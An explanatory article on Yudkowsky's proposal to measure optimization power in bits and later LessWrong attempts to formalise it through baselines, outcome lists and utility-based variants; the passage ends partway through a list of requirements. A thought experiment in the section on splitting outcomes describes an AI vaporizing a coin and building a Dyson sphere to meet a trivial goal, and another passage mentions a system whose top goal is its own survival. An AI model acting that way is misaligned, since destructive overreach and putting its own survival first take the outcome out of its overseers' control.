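# Measuring optimization power in bits: Yudkowsky's proposal and later formalizations of agency

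## What did Yudkowsky propose, and how are the bits counted?

Optimization power is a measure of how strongly a process steers the world toward outcomes that rank high by some standard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, proposed it in 2008 in a series of blog posts. It takes the probability that an outcome at least as good would have occurred without any steering, and expresses that probability on a logarithmic scale, in bits. The process can be a person, a chess program or natural selection, because the measure depends only on results. Most of the discussion since then has taken place on the forum LessWrong and related sites, much of it in comment threads, where commenters have raised several of the best objections.

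Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, gave a first version in September of that year. *Measuring Optimization Power* restated it with refinements about six weeks later.

### The definition

To apply the measure, one starts with an outcome space, the set of outcomes regarded as possible. One also needs a preference ordering, which ranks those outcomes from worse to better without saying by how much. The remaining ingredient is a baseline distribution: the probabilities the outcomes would have on the supposition that no optimization takes place. (People disagree about how to choose it, and the choice matters a lot.) The optimization power behind an outcome x is then

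OP(x) = −log₂ P(outcome at least as good as x)

where P is the baseline probability. An event of probability 1/2^k carries k bits, so a one-in-eight event carries 3 bits and a one-in-1,024 event carries 10. An optimizer that exerts 20 bits, in Yudkowsky's illustration, can hit a target of about one in a million. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, because the raw probabilities quickly become absurd: far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters would go by before one of them matched a Shakespeare play.

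Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gave the standard toy example. There are eight equally likely states, X0 to X7, and a system prefers the higher-numbered ones.

| State reached | States at least as good | Baseline probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| X7 (best) | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| X6 | 2 | 2/8 | 2 |
| X5 | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| X4 | 4 | 4/8 | 1 |
| X3 | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| X0 (worst) | 8 | 8/8 | 0 |

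The score is never negative, and a random outcome usually scores above zero. A state picked at random from the eight scores 1.09 bits on average, so a single score of one or two bits is weak evidence that anything was steering the outcome.

An outcome can also score high without being the best available. A Toyota Corolla contains something like 10^29 atoms, and only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of those atoms would be a car at least as good. The Corolla's score is therefore enormous even though better cars exist, so in Yudkowsky's terms it is optimized but not optimal.

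Scores add across independent tasks. If a system hits a one-in-four target in one task (2 bits) and a one-in-eight target in another (3 bits), the chance of doing at least as well in both is 1/32, which is 5 bits. This assumes that "at least as good" means at least as good in each task separately. Suppose instead that the system ranks pairs of results by their total. If both tasks have Armstrong's eight states and the system reaches X6 in the first and X7 in the second, three of the 64 pairs do at least as well, because X7 in the first and X6 in the second counts as a tie. The joint score is then 4.4 bits.

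Because bits add across repeated tasks, a machine's total can grow without the machine becoming stronger. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of a machine that always reaches the best of a small puzzle's eight states. It scores 3 bits in one round and 6 bits over two. The commenter proposed calling the running total "optimization pressure exerted" and the expected score from a single round "optimization power". The expected score is also unaffected by luck in particular trials. A solver that reaches the best state 99.99% of the time and the second-best state otherwise has an expected score of almost exactly 3 bits, even if three trials happen to yield 2, 2 and 3.

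### How many random tries is that?

In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Armstrong quoted the LessWrong wiki's explanation that a one-in-a-million solution has 19.9 bits because matching it would take a million random tries. He asked what exactly "a million random tries" meant. In probability theory, if each draw from the baseline has probability p of being at least as good as x, the first success takes 1/p draws on average, so k bits correspond to an average of 2^k draws. Individual searches vary considerably. When p is one in a million, half succeed within about 693,000 draws, and 37% still have not succeeded after a million.

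Another commenter asked how to work backward from an outcome's quality to N, the number of randomly generated options from which it was kept as the best. Let q be the fraction of baseline draws that are worse than the outcome, so that a k-bit outcome has q = 1 − 2^(−k). If quality varies continuously, the best of N draws lands at q with density N q^(N−1), since any one of the N draws can be the one at q while the other N−1 fall below it. For a fixed q, the same expression gives the likelihood of each N. It peaks where 1/N + ln q = 0, at N = −1/ln q, which is very nearly 2^k. The peak is at 7.5 for 3 bits and 1,023.5 for 10 bits.

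So a k-bit outcome looks like the best of roughly 2^k random options. But a single outcome gives only a rough estimate of N, the number of options. Any N from about a quarter of the most likely value to 2.7 times that value is at least half as likely, an uncertainty of up to two bits. If a system reaches the best item on a finite list, as with X7, the likelihood has no peak, because 1 − (7/8)^N keeps rising as N grows. The 3 bits are then a ceiling set by the length of the list, and the system might have been capable of far more.

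### What the measure was for

Yudkowsky wanted a way to describe how someone can predict where a process will end up without predicting how it gets there. Someone playing chess against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does. But the same person can confidently predict that Deep Blue will win. *Optimization* contrasts this with billiards, where normally the only way to know where the balls will stop is to work through the collisions. The more powerful someone thinks an optimizer is, the more probability they should put on outcomes near the top of its preference ordering.

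Yudkowsky also wanted the number to serve as evidence. It expresses how surprising an outcome at least that good would be without an optimizer, so a highly optimized outcome should be strong evidence that one is present. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. Evidence depends on how probable the actual outcome is under each hypothesis, but the score gives only the probability of an outcome at least that good without an optimizer. If any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection seems right to me as a matter of probability, though the commenter granted that the inference works if an optimizer is equally likely to exert any number of bits.

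Almost nobody can compute the score for real problems, because nobody can count the better outcomes or assign them baseline probabilities. Yudkowsky accepted this and compared the measure to exact Bayesian updating, the ideal rule for revising beliefs given evidence. People can't carry out that rule in full either, but it defines what their practical methods are meant to approximate.

### The switch and the photon

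*Measuring Optimization Power* also presents the score as a kind of negative entropy. Entropy here is the number of bits of uncertainty about which state a system is in. Suppose a switch saves the world if it is set to 1 and destroys it if set to 0, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to 1 removes one bit of uncertainty and also counts as one bit of optimization power, because the baseline chance of a saved world was a half.

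Total physical entropy cannot fall under the second law of thermodynamics, so that bit of entropy has to go somewhere else, for instance into a photon of waste heat radiated into space. But whoever sets the switch cares about the switch and not the photon, so the world has become more orderly relative to their preferences. On this account, optimization moves disorder from things the optimizer cares about to things it doesn't. Yudkowsky added that a being whose preferences did not divide the world in this way could never optimize anything.

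A commenter asked whether another mind might look at the same event and see a photon maximizer that accidentally hit a switch. The formula doesn't rule this out, because it scores an outcome against a given preference ordering and doesn't determine which ordering a system actually has.

Armstrong found that the comparison with entropy fails when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a system ends up in X7 half the time and in X4 the other half. The rule for entropy would be to average the two values, 3 and 1, and add one bit for the uncertainty about which state obtains. That makes 3 bits, the same as reaching X7 for certain. But an even gamble between the best state and a middling one is plainly worse than a guarantee of the best, so uncertainty can't add to optimization power as it does to entropy.

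### The objection about effort

The formula doesn't count how much work the optimizer does. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter, pointed out under *Optimization* that if one ignores the number of evaluations, the time and the resources, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search. Exhaustive search tries every possibility and picks the best, so it gets the maximum score on any finite problem.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued in the same thread that the size of a target is a poor guide to how hard it is to hit. A tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly toward it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has no structure or a misleading one. Phil Goetz gave the example of choosing a list of numbers to make the corresponding vector as short as possible. The answer is always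 all zeros. With 100 numbers, each taking one of 1,024 values, that answer scores 1,000 bits, and with 200 numbers it scores 2,000, though the problem is no harder.

In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Toby compared two tasks. In the first, a program must output 10 million bits in which no two adjacent bits are the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can produce one. In the second, the 10 million bits must form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. This task is much harder, but it scores lower because vastly more strings qualify.

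Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string looks easy because a human sees the short program at once, and inventing it feels effortless. For a searcher that tries random strings and learns only "success" or "failure", the alternating string is the harder of the two. Another commenter answered that this depends on the tester giving so little information. If it returned a graded score, the alternating string would again be far easier, because the searcher could fix one bit at a time.

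A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* gave the sharpest version of the objection by comparing two tasks. The first is to find the number y that makes x + y equal a given z, which is subtraction. The second is to find true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula that make the formula true, a problem known as satisfiability, for which the commenter noted that no efficient general method was known. It is easy to choose versions of both tasks in which one possible answer in 2^100 is correct. Both solvers then score 100 bits, so a pocket calculator gets the same score as a machine that could solve a huge range of hard problems.

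### Whole systems, and intelligence as efficiency

Armstrong replied to Tyler that the score belongs to a whole system, made up of the agent, its code, its hardware and the power available to it. Exhaustive search wins only if the system has unlimited time. If someone will smash an AI in a year unless it produces something, and the AI spends that year on exhaustive search, it achieves nothing and scores zero. Tyler agreed that this largely answered the exhaustive-search objection, but insisted that someone has to specify the limits, because otherwise ten minutes and ten years of search get different scores and the measure is not well defined.

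This reply implies that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant, and that a naive search program spread across the internet has more than a much better program on a wartime computer. Armstrong accepted both implications. The number measures what a system achieves in its circumstances, so it is of little use for comparing algorithms, which is what their designers mostly want to do.

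Yudkowsky distinguished optimization power from intelligence. He told Legg that the difficulty a person feels in solving a problem, the optimization power exerted in solving it, and the intelligence used are three different things. Deep Blue's programmers did their work once and could then win any number of games at the press of a button, but the machine still exerted optimization power in every game. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Efficiency is optimization power divided by the resources used. He rated natural selection as stupid because it needed billions of years and an entire planet of experiments to build the butterfly. The cross-domain requirement excludes specialists such as bees and beavers, which build hives and dams respectively but can't do each other's job. A human who watches both can learn to do either.

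The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing optimization power by resources makes little sense. He preferred a production function, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of all its inputs and features, and so shows how much an extra unit of each input adds. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, posted in October 2008, Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "very naive" and amounted to handwaving. He compared a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion arithmetic operations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratio is the same, but the second mind is probably much better designed.

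The arithmetic of random search supports his claim. A trillion is about 2^40, so random search would need about a trillion draws to reach 40 bits. If each draw took only one operation, the first mind would do no better than chance. Doubling the number of draws adds only one bit, so random search would need about 10^24 draws to reach 80 bits, while the second mind needs two trillion operations.

Yudkowsky's fallback was a partial ordering. If two systems have the same resources, the one that does better is more intelligent, though some pairs of systems may not be comparable. Even this requires a way to tell when resources are the same. If one machine has more memory and the other a faster processor, someone has to decide how much memory a unit of processing is worth. Market prices would provide an exchange rate, but he pointed out that using them only leaves the valuation to traders, and that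 they don't help measure how smart the whole economy is.

Yudkowsky also did not say which domains count or how to weigh them. The domains can't include every possible one, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Toby asked for one worked example that gave a figure for intelligence instead of optimization power, but the thread contains none.

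Accounting for efficiency doesn't fix the comparison between subtraction and satisfiability either. The calculator gets its 100 bits with far fewer operations than the satisfiability solver, so dividing by resources ranks the calculator higher. Only breadth could reverse that ranking, since a great many other problems translate into satisfiability, but breadth is the part of the definition that Yudkowsky didn't quantify.

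## How far does the number depend on the baseline and the list of outcomes?

An outcome's score depends on which other outcomes are on the list. Armstrong, building on an example of Tim Tyler's, described an agent that has to print a whole number, zero or larger, and wants the number to be as small as possible, so it prints 0. A ten-digit printer can print 10^10 different numbers, and 0 is the best of them, so the agent scores 33.2 bits. On a twenty-digit printer, the same action scores 66.4 bits. As with Goetz's list of zeros, the task is no harder, and the score rises only because the list includes more outcomes that are worse.

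| Number printed | Bits, ten-digit printer | Bits, twenty-digit printer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.2 | 66.4 |
| 9 | 29.9 | 63.1 |
| 999 | 23.3 | 56.5 |

Every row rises by the same 33.2 bits, because the extra numbers are all worse than the ones in the table. They increase the total but not the count of numbers at least as good as the one printed. Printing 0 therefore still scores 3.3 bits more than printing 9 on either printer. Adding worse outcomes to a list doesn't affect comparisons within one task, but it invalidates comparisons between tasks, and it means that a score of 60 bits isn't impressive in itself.

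Padding the list with better outcomes distorts the scores more. Adding eight states better than X7 to the eight equally likely states in the earlier example lowers X7 from 3 bits to 0.83 and X6 from 2 bits to 0.68, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 bit to 0.15. Whoever draws up the list has to decide how many unattained better outcomes to include, and for most real goals nobody knows how many there are.

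mattmacdermott (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, recommended using a default probability distribution even where counting is possible. A commenter on the post showed what can happen otherwise. Make "the laws of physics hold" the best outcome on the list, then add a vast number of ways to break them. With a million such ways, anything that ever happens scores 19.9 bits. If the outcomes have probabilities, the broken-physics ones get almost none, and adding them changes the score by almost nothing.

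### Splitting outcomes

A score based on counting also depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. If someone splits each of the four worst of the eight states into ten versions, for example by recording the colour of the wreckage, the list grows to 44 entries. Only two are at least as good as X6, so its score rises from 2 bits to 4.46, although nothing in the world has changed. If one fixes the probabilities before splitting the states, the ten versions of X0 share X0's original probability of one-eighth. The chance of doing at least as well as X6 is still a quarter, so the score stays at 2 bits.

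A split still affects the score if the system prefers one part to the other. If X6 is split this way, the better half scores 2.42 bits and the worse half 2. The score ought to change here, because the preference ordering has changed.

The preference ordering can also cap the score, no matter how finely the outcomes are divided. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads on its next flip. The AI might vaporize the coin, then build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star, to power an endless check that the coin is gone. It still scores only about one bit, because an ordinary coin has an even chance of not landing heads anyway.

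Counting outcomes doesn't work when the list is infinite. A commenter replying to Armstrong imagined someone who wants the largest number possible and comes up with a million. Infinitely many numbers are better and only finitely many are worse, so the score is zero, as it would be for any other number. Assigning probabilities to the outcomes avoids this problem, but the score then depends on the probabilities chosen. A million scores a million bits if the baseline chance of reaching at least n is 1/2^n, but only 19.9 bits if that chance is 1/(n + 1).

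Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the probabilities. Even if every outcome gets the same probability, the result depends on what the list treats as a single outcome. *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky's original post, also allows for baselines that are nothing like random noise. People who judge a solution usually presume a base level of intelligence, so an answer that is obvious to them seems likely and gets little credit, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would find it very hard. According to the post, this habit partly explains why many people in 2008 complained that AI had made no progress, since they were measuring machines against what humans find effortless.

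### What "without the optimizer" means

A participant in the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave a clean case of a baseline without the optimizer. A robot tidies a room. Someone who knows the household is almost sure that the room would otherwise stay messy, and puts the chance of its ending up tidy at 1 in 2,048. The robot scores 11 bits. (A plain count of the two outcomes, tidy and untidy, would give it one bit.)

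Armstrong noticed in 2012 that even this case requires treating different worlds as the same outcome. A full description of a final world includes whether the robot is in it, so a tidy room with the robot and a tidy room without it are different worlds. To say that the robot achieved something with a 1 in 2,048 chance, we have to ignore that difference. Armstrong concluded that the measure needs some coarse-graining, meaning a rule about which details to ignore, but he didn't supply one. Such a rule is easy to write for a tidy room, but much harder for a system whose presence changes nearly everything. The formula also seems to break down if a system's top goal is its own survival, because the chance that it survives is zero without the system, and minus the logarithm of zero is infinite.

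*Robust Constraint*, an unsigned work in progress, describes a related dilemma about where to draw the system's boundary. If the outcomes include the agent, the baseline already includes its effects. If they leave the agent out, the baseline involves an intervention on the world that someone has to specify.

Alex Altair, an AI safety researcher, had asked in 2012 what that intervention would be. The matter that makes up the optimizer could be gone, it could be present but inactive, or the optimizer could never have existed. If it is inactive, he asked, what counts as doing nothing? These choices can lead to very different results. For example, a guard who sleeps on duty may still deter burglars who would not be deterred if nobody had hired a guard. Altair found the question easier for an AI in a black box than for evolution or a forest fire.

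A commenter suggested leaving the optimizer in place and replacing its output with random noise. For an AI that acts on the world only through a one-gigabit network connection, the baseline would give equal probability to each of the 2^(10^9) signals it could send in a second. For a person, the noise would cover every pattern of nerve impulses that could travel down the spinal cord. This baseline has the advantage of separating optimization power from physical power. A paralysed person would not score lower for failing to raise an arm, because no signal from the brain would have raised it.

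The separation is only partial. If a person's nerve signals have no effect on the outcome, every signal does equally well and the score is zero. Another commenter pointed out that the result also depends on where the injury is, since brain damage changes the signals themselves while nerve damage doesn't.

Altair rejected the noise baseline for three reasons. Many optimization processes, such as natural selection or a car factory, have no clear boundary or list of possible outputs. Treating all outputs as equally likely needs its own justification. Random output can also be very destructive, which makes it an odd default. Random signals to a car's controls make it jerk around and hit things, whereas a car with no capability just sits there. If one random drive in 1,024 ended without damage, a parked car would score 10 bits for staying undamaged.

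The commenter replied that one can compare an evolved genome with a random strand of DNA, and that a car controlled by zero intelligence is one whose controls someone moves blindly. The first reply works where there is a natural unit of output, such as a genome. The second mostly restates the proposal, and someone who asks what a driver achieved may well be using the parked car as the baseline instead.

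*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) makes the choice of baseline explicit by comparing the agent with a reference agent. This could be an agent that always takes a "null action" and lets the environment run its course, which gives a baseline distribution for each later moment. The score then also depends on which moment is chosen. Suppose the owner of the messy room comes home on Sunday and has an even chance of tidying it if it is still messy. The robot that scored 11 bits on Friday then scores only 1 bit on Sunday, even though the room is just as tidy.

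Removing the optimizer can even improve the outcome. Daniel Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a thought experiment that philosophers use to argue that people can be responsible for an act they could not have avoided. In Filan's version, a fairly good Go player is thinking hard about how to win. Unknown to the player, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind them and will take over if they vanish or start to play really badly. The player's side would be more likely to win without them, yet they are plainly not trying to lose. If Shin would win 99% of the time, the player's victory scores about 0.01 bits.

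The definition of the baseline is ambiguous. Yudkowsky described it as the case with no optimization processes around. *SEQ RERUN: Measuring Optimization Power*, a 2012 repost, reproduces a wiki summary that instead uses how improbable the goals would be "if that process were not present", which removes only the process being measured. Filan's example is a problem for the second version because Shin stays in the room. The first version removes Shin, but it also removes the opponent, so there is no game to win.

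One respondent to Filan argued that if the player really wants their side to win, not letting Shin play is a failure of optimization. The player would be better described as optimizing for a win without help. The respondent admitted that one could redescribe any behaviour as successful this way unless one restricts goals to simple ones, as the researcher Vanessa Kosoy does with a complexity-based weighting.

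In the opposite case, two people are both needed to achieve something, so removing either one makes the result very unlikely and each gets the full score. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* asks whether the Bible optimizes the world or whether the credit belongs to the people who wrote it. A commenter answered that credit doesn't have to add up to 100%, since a chain with ten links fails if any one of them does. That is reasonable, but it means that adding up the contributors' scores doesn't give the group's score.

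Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, raised a different problem, which concerns getting the baseline from one's own beliefs. Suppose a friend is driving someone to the airport in a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict any single turn but is confident that they will arrive. To score the friend, one might imagine the car turning at random at every junction. With ten junctions, three choices at each and one correct route, arriving would score 15.8 bits.

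But the passenger's beliefs don't support that baseline. The passenger can't predict the turns but expects the car to reach the airport on time whichever route it takes, believing that the friend is steering toward it. To get the random driver, the passenger has to forget the friend's agency while keeping every other belief unchanged. Demski suspects that any written procedure for doing this would need an "agency detector" to pick out what to forget. If so, the score can be used to check agents that someone has already found, but not to find them.

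### Does the score describe the world or the observer?

Garrett Baker argued in the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that a measure built on probabilities makes optimization depend on ignorance. As someone learns more about how an agent works, its behaviour surprises them less, so by this measure it is less optimized. Someone who writes an optimization algorithm and knows what result it will reach would have to say that it isn't an optimization algorithm. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* gives the similar example of Elon Musk, whom many people consider a powerful optimizer, although a sufficiently good predictor would not have been surprised when Tesla and SpaceX succeeded.

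Altair answered that the score is how surprised someone would be by the outcome if they believed no optimizer was present, and that Baker had the wrong surprise in mind. Once they know an optimizer is there, its success stops being surprising, but the score doesn't change.

Baker objected that nothing would ever be an optimizer to someone who knows everything. To Baker, defining optimization through beliefs seemed like defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Altair then defined optimization as what happens when a system's state moves up an ordering, and used bits only to measure how much of it there is. Altair compared this to length, which measures how much of an object there is without defining what an object is.

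Another commenter thought that length is a property of objects in a way that these bits aren't, and gave the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If every possible state counts equally, the score is the same in both places. Unequal probabilities can capture the difference in difficulty: if the baseline chance of having a taco within the hour is 1 in 4 in Berkeley and 1 in 1,048,576 in the desert, the scores are 2 bits and 20 bits. The commenter objected that this assumes the answer, because knowing that tacos are unlikely in deserts is most of knowing that they are hard to get there. On this view, finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem".

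Altair's reply succeeds against the literal form of Baker's objection, that more knowledge drives the score toward zero. The tidying robot scores 11 bits even if the observer understands it completely, and the score goes up if the observer becomes more confident that the room would otherwise stay messy.

Even with this reply, the robot's score still depends on what the observer knows. Suppose the household is deterministic and the observer knows everything about it. Without the robot, the room would either certainly stay messy or certainly end up tidy. The robot's score is infinite in the first case and zero in the second. Optimizers can therefore still exist under complete knowledge, but none can have a score between zero and infinity. The robot gets 11 bits only because the observer is slightly unsure what the household would do without it.

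The participant who proposed the robot responded to worries about imagined worlds by suggesting a controlled experiment. The experimenter would set up the messy room the same way with and without the robot, and record what happens in each case. This is an improvement because two observers with different beliefs would get the same number from the same trials. If the room ends up tidy in one out of 64 trials without the robot, the score is 6 bits.

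The phrase "the same way" raises the same difficulty again. If the experimenters reproduce the household exactly, a deterministic world gives the same result every time, and the score is again zero or infinite. To get a score in between, they have to let some things vary, such as the day of the week or the owner's mood, and someone has to choose which. The score is objective once everyone agrees on that choice, but the taco commenter was right that it depends mostly on what is chosen.

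### Baselines that favour simple outcomes

One participant in the same discussion hoped to avoid this dependence on observers by using description complexity (also called Kolmogorov complexity), the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. On this account, an ice cube is simpler than the same amount of liquid water, regardless of what anyone knows about either. In 2008, a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* had already suggested using a Solomonoff prior, which gives simple objects more probability than complicated ones.

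Dingle and Hutter (2026), in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, worked out how a distribution of this kind affects random search. They used algorithmic probability, the chance that a random program prints a given object and then stops, which is about 1/2^K for an object of description complexity K. Suppose exactly one of the 2^n strings of n bits is the best. Finding it takes 2^n draws on average if every string is equally likely, but about 2^K draws if strings are sampled by algorithmic probability, where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the best string when given n.

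For simple problems K is small. A short program can list all the strings, evaluate each one and print the best one, so the best string has a description no longer than that program, however large n is. In one of their examples the goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and the best string is all 1s. If the goal is instead to match a particular random string as closely as possible, the best string is that string, so K is close to n and the two kinds of sampling take about equally long.

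Dingle and Hutter were writing about search, but the same probabilities could serve as a baseline for Yudkowsky's score. A string of 1,000 ones scores 1,000 bits on a uniform baseline but about K bits on the algorithmic one, and K doesn't grow with the length of the string. Toby's ten-million-bit alternating string would also lose nearly all of its score. This baseline therefore partly addresses the complaint that trivial tasks score too high.

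This baseline has its own problems. No program can compute description complexity for every object. The value also shifts by a constant that depends on the programming language, and on a list of eight states that constant could be larger than the score. The worst outcomes become more likely along with the best, since a string of zeros is as simple as a string of ones. Dingle and Hutter also show that the best outcome for one simple goal is far more likely to be among the best or worst for another than it would be under a uniform distribution. A high score on this baseline may therefore be poor evidence about which goal a process was pursuing.

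The result also depends on what information the random programs start with. If they start with the whole problem, every optimum becomes simple, because exhaustive search is a short program and algorithmic probability doesn't depend on how long a program runs. The pocket calculator that subtracts and the machine that solves satisfiability would then both score only a few bits. Dingle and Hutter mention a variant called the speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that run longer. As a baseline, it would give little probability to answers that only a long computation can find, so it might rank the satisfiability solver above the calculator if no fast method exists for the formulas being solved.

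## Can the measure take account of how much better one outcome is than another?

Yudkowsky's score uses only the ranking of outcomes, so it ignores how much better one is than another. In the example with eight equally likely states, X6 scores 2 bits whether it is almost as good as X7 or barely better than X5. Altair complained about this in 2012. Two systems can reach equally good outcomes and get the same score, even if one could have done far better and the other only slightly better.

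A ranking of outcomes also isn't enough to determine how good a gamble is. That requires a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The value of a gamble is then its expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities.

Armstrong showed the problem with the same coin flip between X7 and X4 that undermined the comparison with entropy. Averaging the scores of the two outcomes gives 2 bits, the same as reaching X6 for certain. Armstrong then changed the utilities but kept the ranking the same.

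| Utilities of the eight states | Expected utility of the coin flip | Utility of X6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7, in order | 5.5 | 6 |
| The same, but X7 is worth ten trillion | about 5 trillion | 6 |
| X7 is worth ten trillion and X6 is worth one less | about 5 trillion | about 10 trillion |

The coin flip and X6 both score 2 bits in every row, but the coin flip is slightly worse in the first row, vastly better in the second and vastly worse in the third.

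Armstrong next treated every possible gamble over the eight states as an outcome and weighted them all equally. Reaching X7 for certain then scores infinity, because it is a single point among infinitely many gambles and has a baseline probability of zero. If one still averages scores, a gamble with any chance of X7, however small, also scores infinity, even if it almost always ends in X0.

A commenter answered that one should score a gamble by the share of gambles with at least as much expected utility, instead of averaging. Suppose there are only two states, one good and one bad. A tenth of the possible gambles are at least as good as a 90% chance of the good state, so that chance scores 3.3 bits. Certainty of the good state still scores infinity, which the commenter accepted because nobody is ever certain of a real outcome. Armstrong was uncomfortable with listing gambles as outcomes,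 since a Bayesian regards them as uncertainty about what will happen, not as extra outcomes.

*Measuring Optimization Power* had suggested scoring the plan instead of the outcome. A plan scores higher when a smaller share of the possible plans have an expected utility at least as high. A program that picks the fourth-best of 1,024 equally weighted plans scores 8 bits. This method can handle gambles, because each plan has a single expected utility. But the score again depends only on rank, so it is 8 bits whether the three better plans are slightly or enormously better.

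### Altair's growth rate

Altair's 2012 proposal tracks expected utility over time. Altair wanted the score to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. A constant positive score should also mean exponential growth, because optimizers tend to use their gains to improve themselves further. The speed of the rise fails the growth requirement, since a constant speed gives a straight line. Dividing the speed by the level of expected utility gives exponential growth, but the sign comes out wrong when expected utility is negative. Altair therefore divided by the absolute value:

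OP = (rate of change of expected utility) / |expected utility|

If expected utility is 50 and rising by 5 a year, the score is 0.1 per year. Adding 50 to the utility of every outcome changes no preferences, but it lowers the score to 0.05. Subtracting 50 instead makes the formula divide by zero.

The formula needs a true zero of utility, and the standard theory doesn't provide one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. But those choices don't determine the unit or the zero point of the utility scale, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

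Altair suggested that having no resources could be the true zero, since an AI can do nothing without hardware and energy, nor can evolution without certain chemicals and energy. A commenter replied that this confuses how good the world is now with the resources for making it better later. The reply seems right, because someone who cares only about saving a forest can die penniless with the forest intact. The commenter also rejected the growth requirement, arguing that expected utility should grow exponentially only if the optimizer is becoming more powerful.

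AlexMennen, another commenter, found a measure that doesn't need a true zero. It takes the expected utility of the agent's chosen option, subtracts the average over all the options, and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the utilities are. If eight options are worth 0 to 7, choosing the best scores 1.53. If the best is instead worth ten trillion, choosing it scores 2.65, and choosing the second-best scores −0.38 because it is now far below average. The score responds to the size of the gaps between options, but it is no longer a number of bits.

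### Utilities as code lengths

In 2021 John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, found a direct way to turn utilities into bits. It relies on a result from information theory. The most efficient code for a set of outcomes gives an outcome of probability P a description of −log₂ P bits, so that likely outcomes get short descriptions. To use this, assign each outcome x the probability

P(x) = 2^U(x) / Z

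where U(x) is its utility and Z is the sum of 2^U over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The description of x then takes log₂ Z − U(x) bits. Since log₂ Z is the same for every outcome, each extra unit of utility shortens the description by exactly one bit. Maximizing expected utility is therefore the same as minimizing expected description length.

With utilities from 0 to 7, Z is 255. X7 takes 0.99 bits to describe, X6 takes 1.99 and X0 takes 7.99. Armstrong's coin flip takes 2.49 bits on average, half a bit more than X6, and has an expected utility half a unit lower.

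Here P is a description of the world the optimizer is steering toward, not a forecast. Wentworth's example is a builder who turns a pile of lumber into a house. A code designed for a world that probably contains a house gives the finished house a shorter description than the lumber.

The expected description length is the entropy of the actual outcome plus the KL divergence between the actual distribution and P, which measures in bits how far the actual distribution departs from P. If the entropy can't change, the optimizer can reduce the expected description length only by bringing the actual distribution closer to P.

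A commenter wondered how this could work for a goal with no upper limit, such as making paperclips, since no description can be shorter than zero bits. Wentworth proposed capping the number of paperclips and then raising the cap. Every description grows without limit as the cap rises, but a world with one more paperclip always takes one bit less to describe than a world without it.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* accepted the equivalence but pointed out that these bits are just units of utility. If all the utilities double, every preference stays the same, but the gap between X7 and X6 grows from 1 bit to 2. Wentworth had also noted that each utility function corresponds to a family of distributions, one for each choice of scale. So the result correctly restates expected utility maximization, but it doesn't determine how much optimization took place until someone fixes the scale.

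An example from a commenter called localdeity shows how different these bits are from Yudkowsky's. Someone likes three-quarters of 2^100 possible states and dislikes the rest. Knowing that the world is in a liked state shortens the state's description from 100 bits to 99.58, so Yudkowsky's score is 0.42 bits, however strongly the person prefers the liked states. localdeity thought such a small number counted against linking utility to compression. Wentworth thought it was correct, since a target that large is easy to hit. But in Wentworth's formula, the gap between liked and disliked states is 1 bit if their utilities differ by 1, and 10 bits if they differ by 10.

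### A share of the baseline's utility

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also tried a formula of its own, meant to give more credit for reaching the second-best of three outcomes when it is almost as good as the best. The formula subtracts the worst outcome's utility from every outcome's utility, then finds the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score is minus the base-two logarithm of that share. With utilities from 0 to 7, the eight states' utilities add up to 28 and the best two states account for 13 of that, so X6 scores log₂(28/13), or 1.11 bits.

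Changing the unit or zero point of utility doesn't affect this score. But the formula fails in the three-outcome case that motivated it. The worst outcome contributes nothing, so the other two make up the whole total, and the second-best scores zero no matter how good it is.

The scores also change if we add an impossible outcome with very low utility, but they don't move toward zero as the post warned they would. If the impossible outcome is worth −1,000, the share for X6 becomes 2,013/8,028 and its score rises to almost exactly 2 bits. All the real outcomes are then about equally far above the worst one, so the formula gives nearly the same scores as Yudkowsky's.

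A commenter proposed measuring from the default outcome instead of the worst, but mattmacdermott replied that the average gain over the default is zero by definition, so the formula would divide by zero.

### Six requirements

In August 2023 mattmacdermott and a co-author named Alexander worked from the other end. They listed the properties a measure should have and asked which formulas have them. The measure takes three inputs: the baseline distribution, the distribution that an action actually produces, and a utility function. They had six formal requirements:

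1. Small changes to the inputs make only small changes to the score.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number doesn't change the score.
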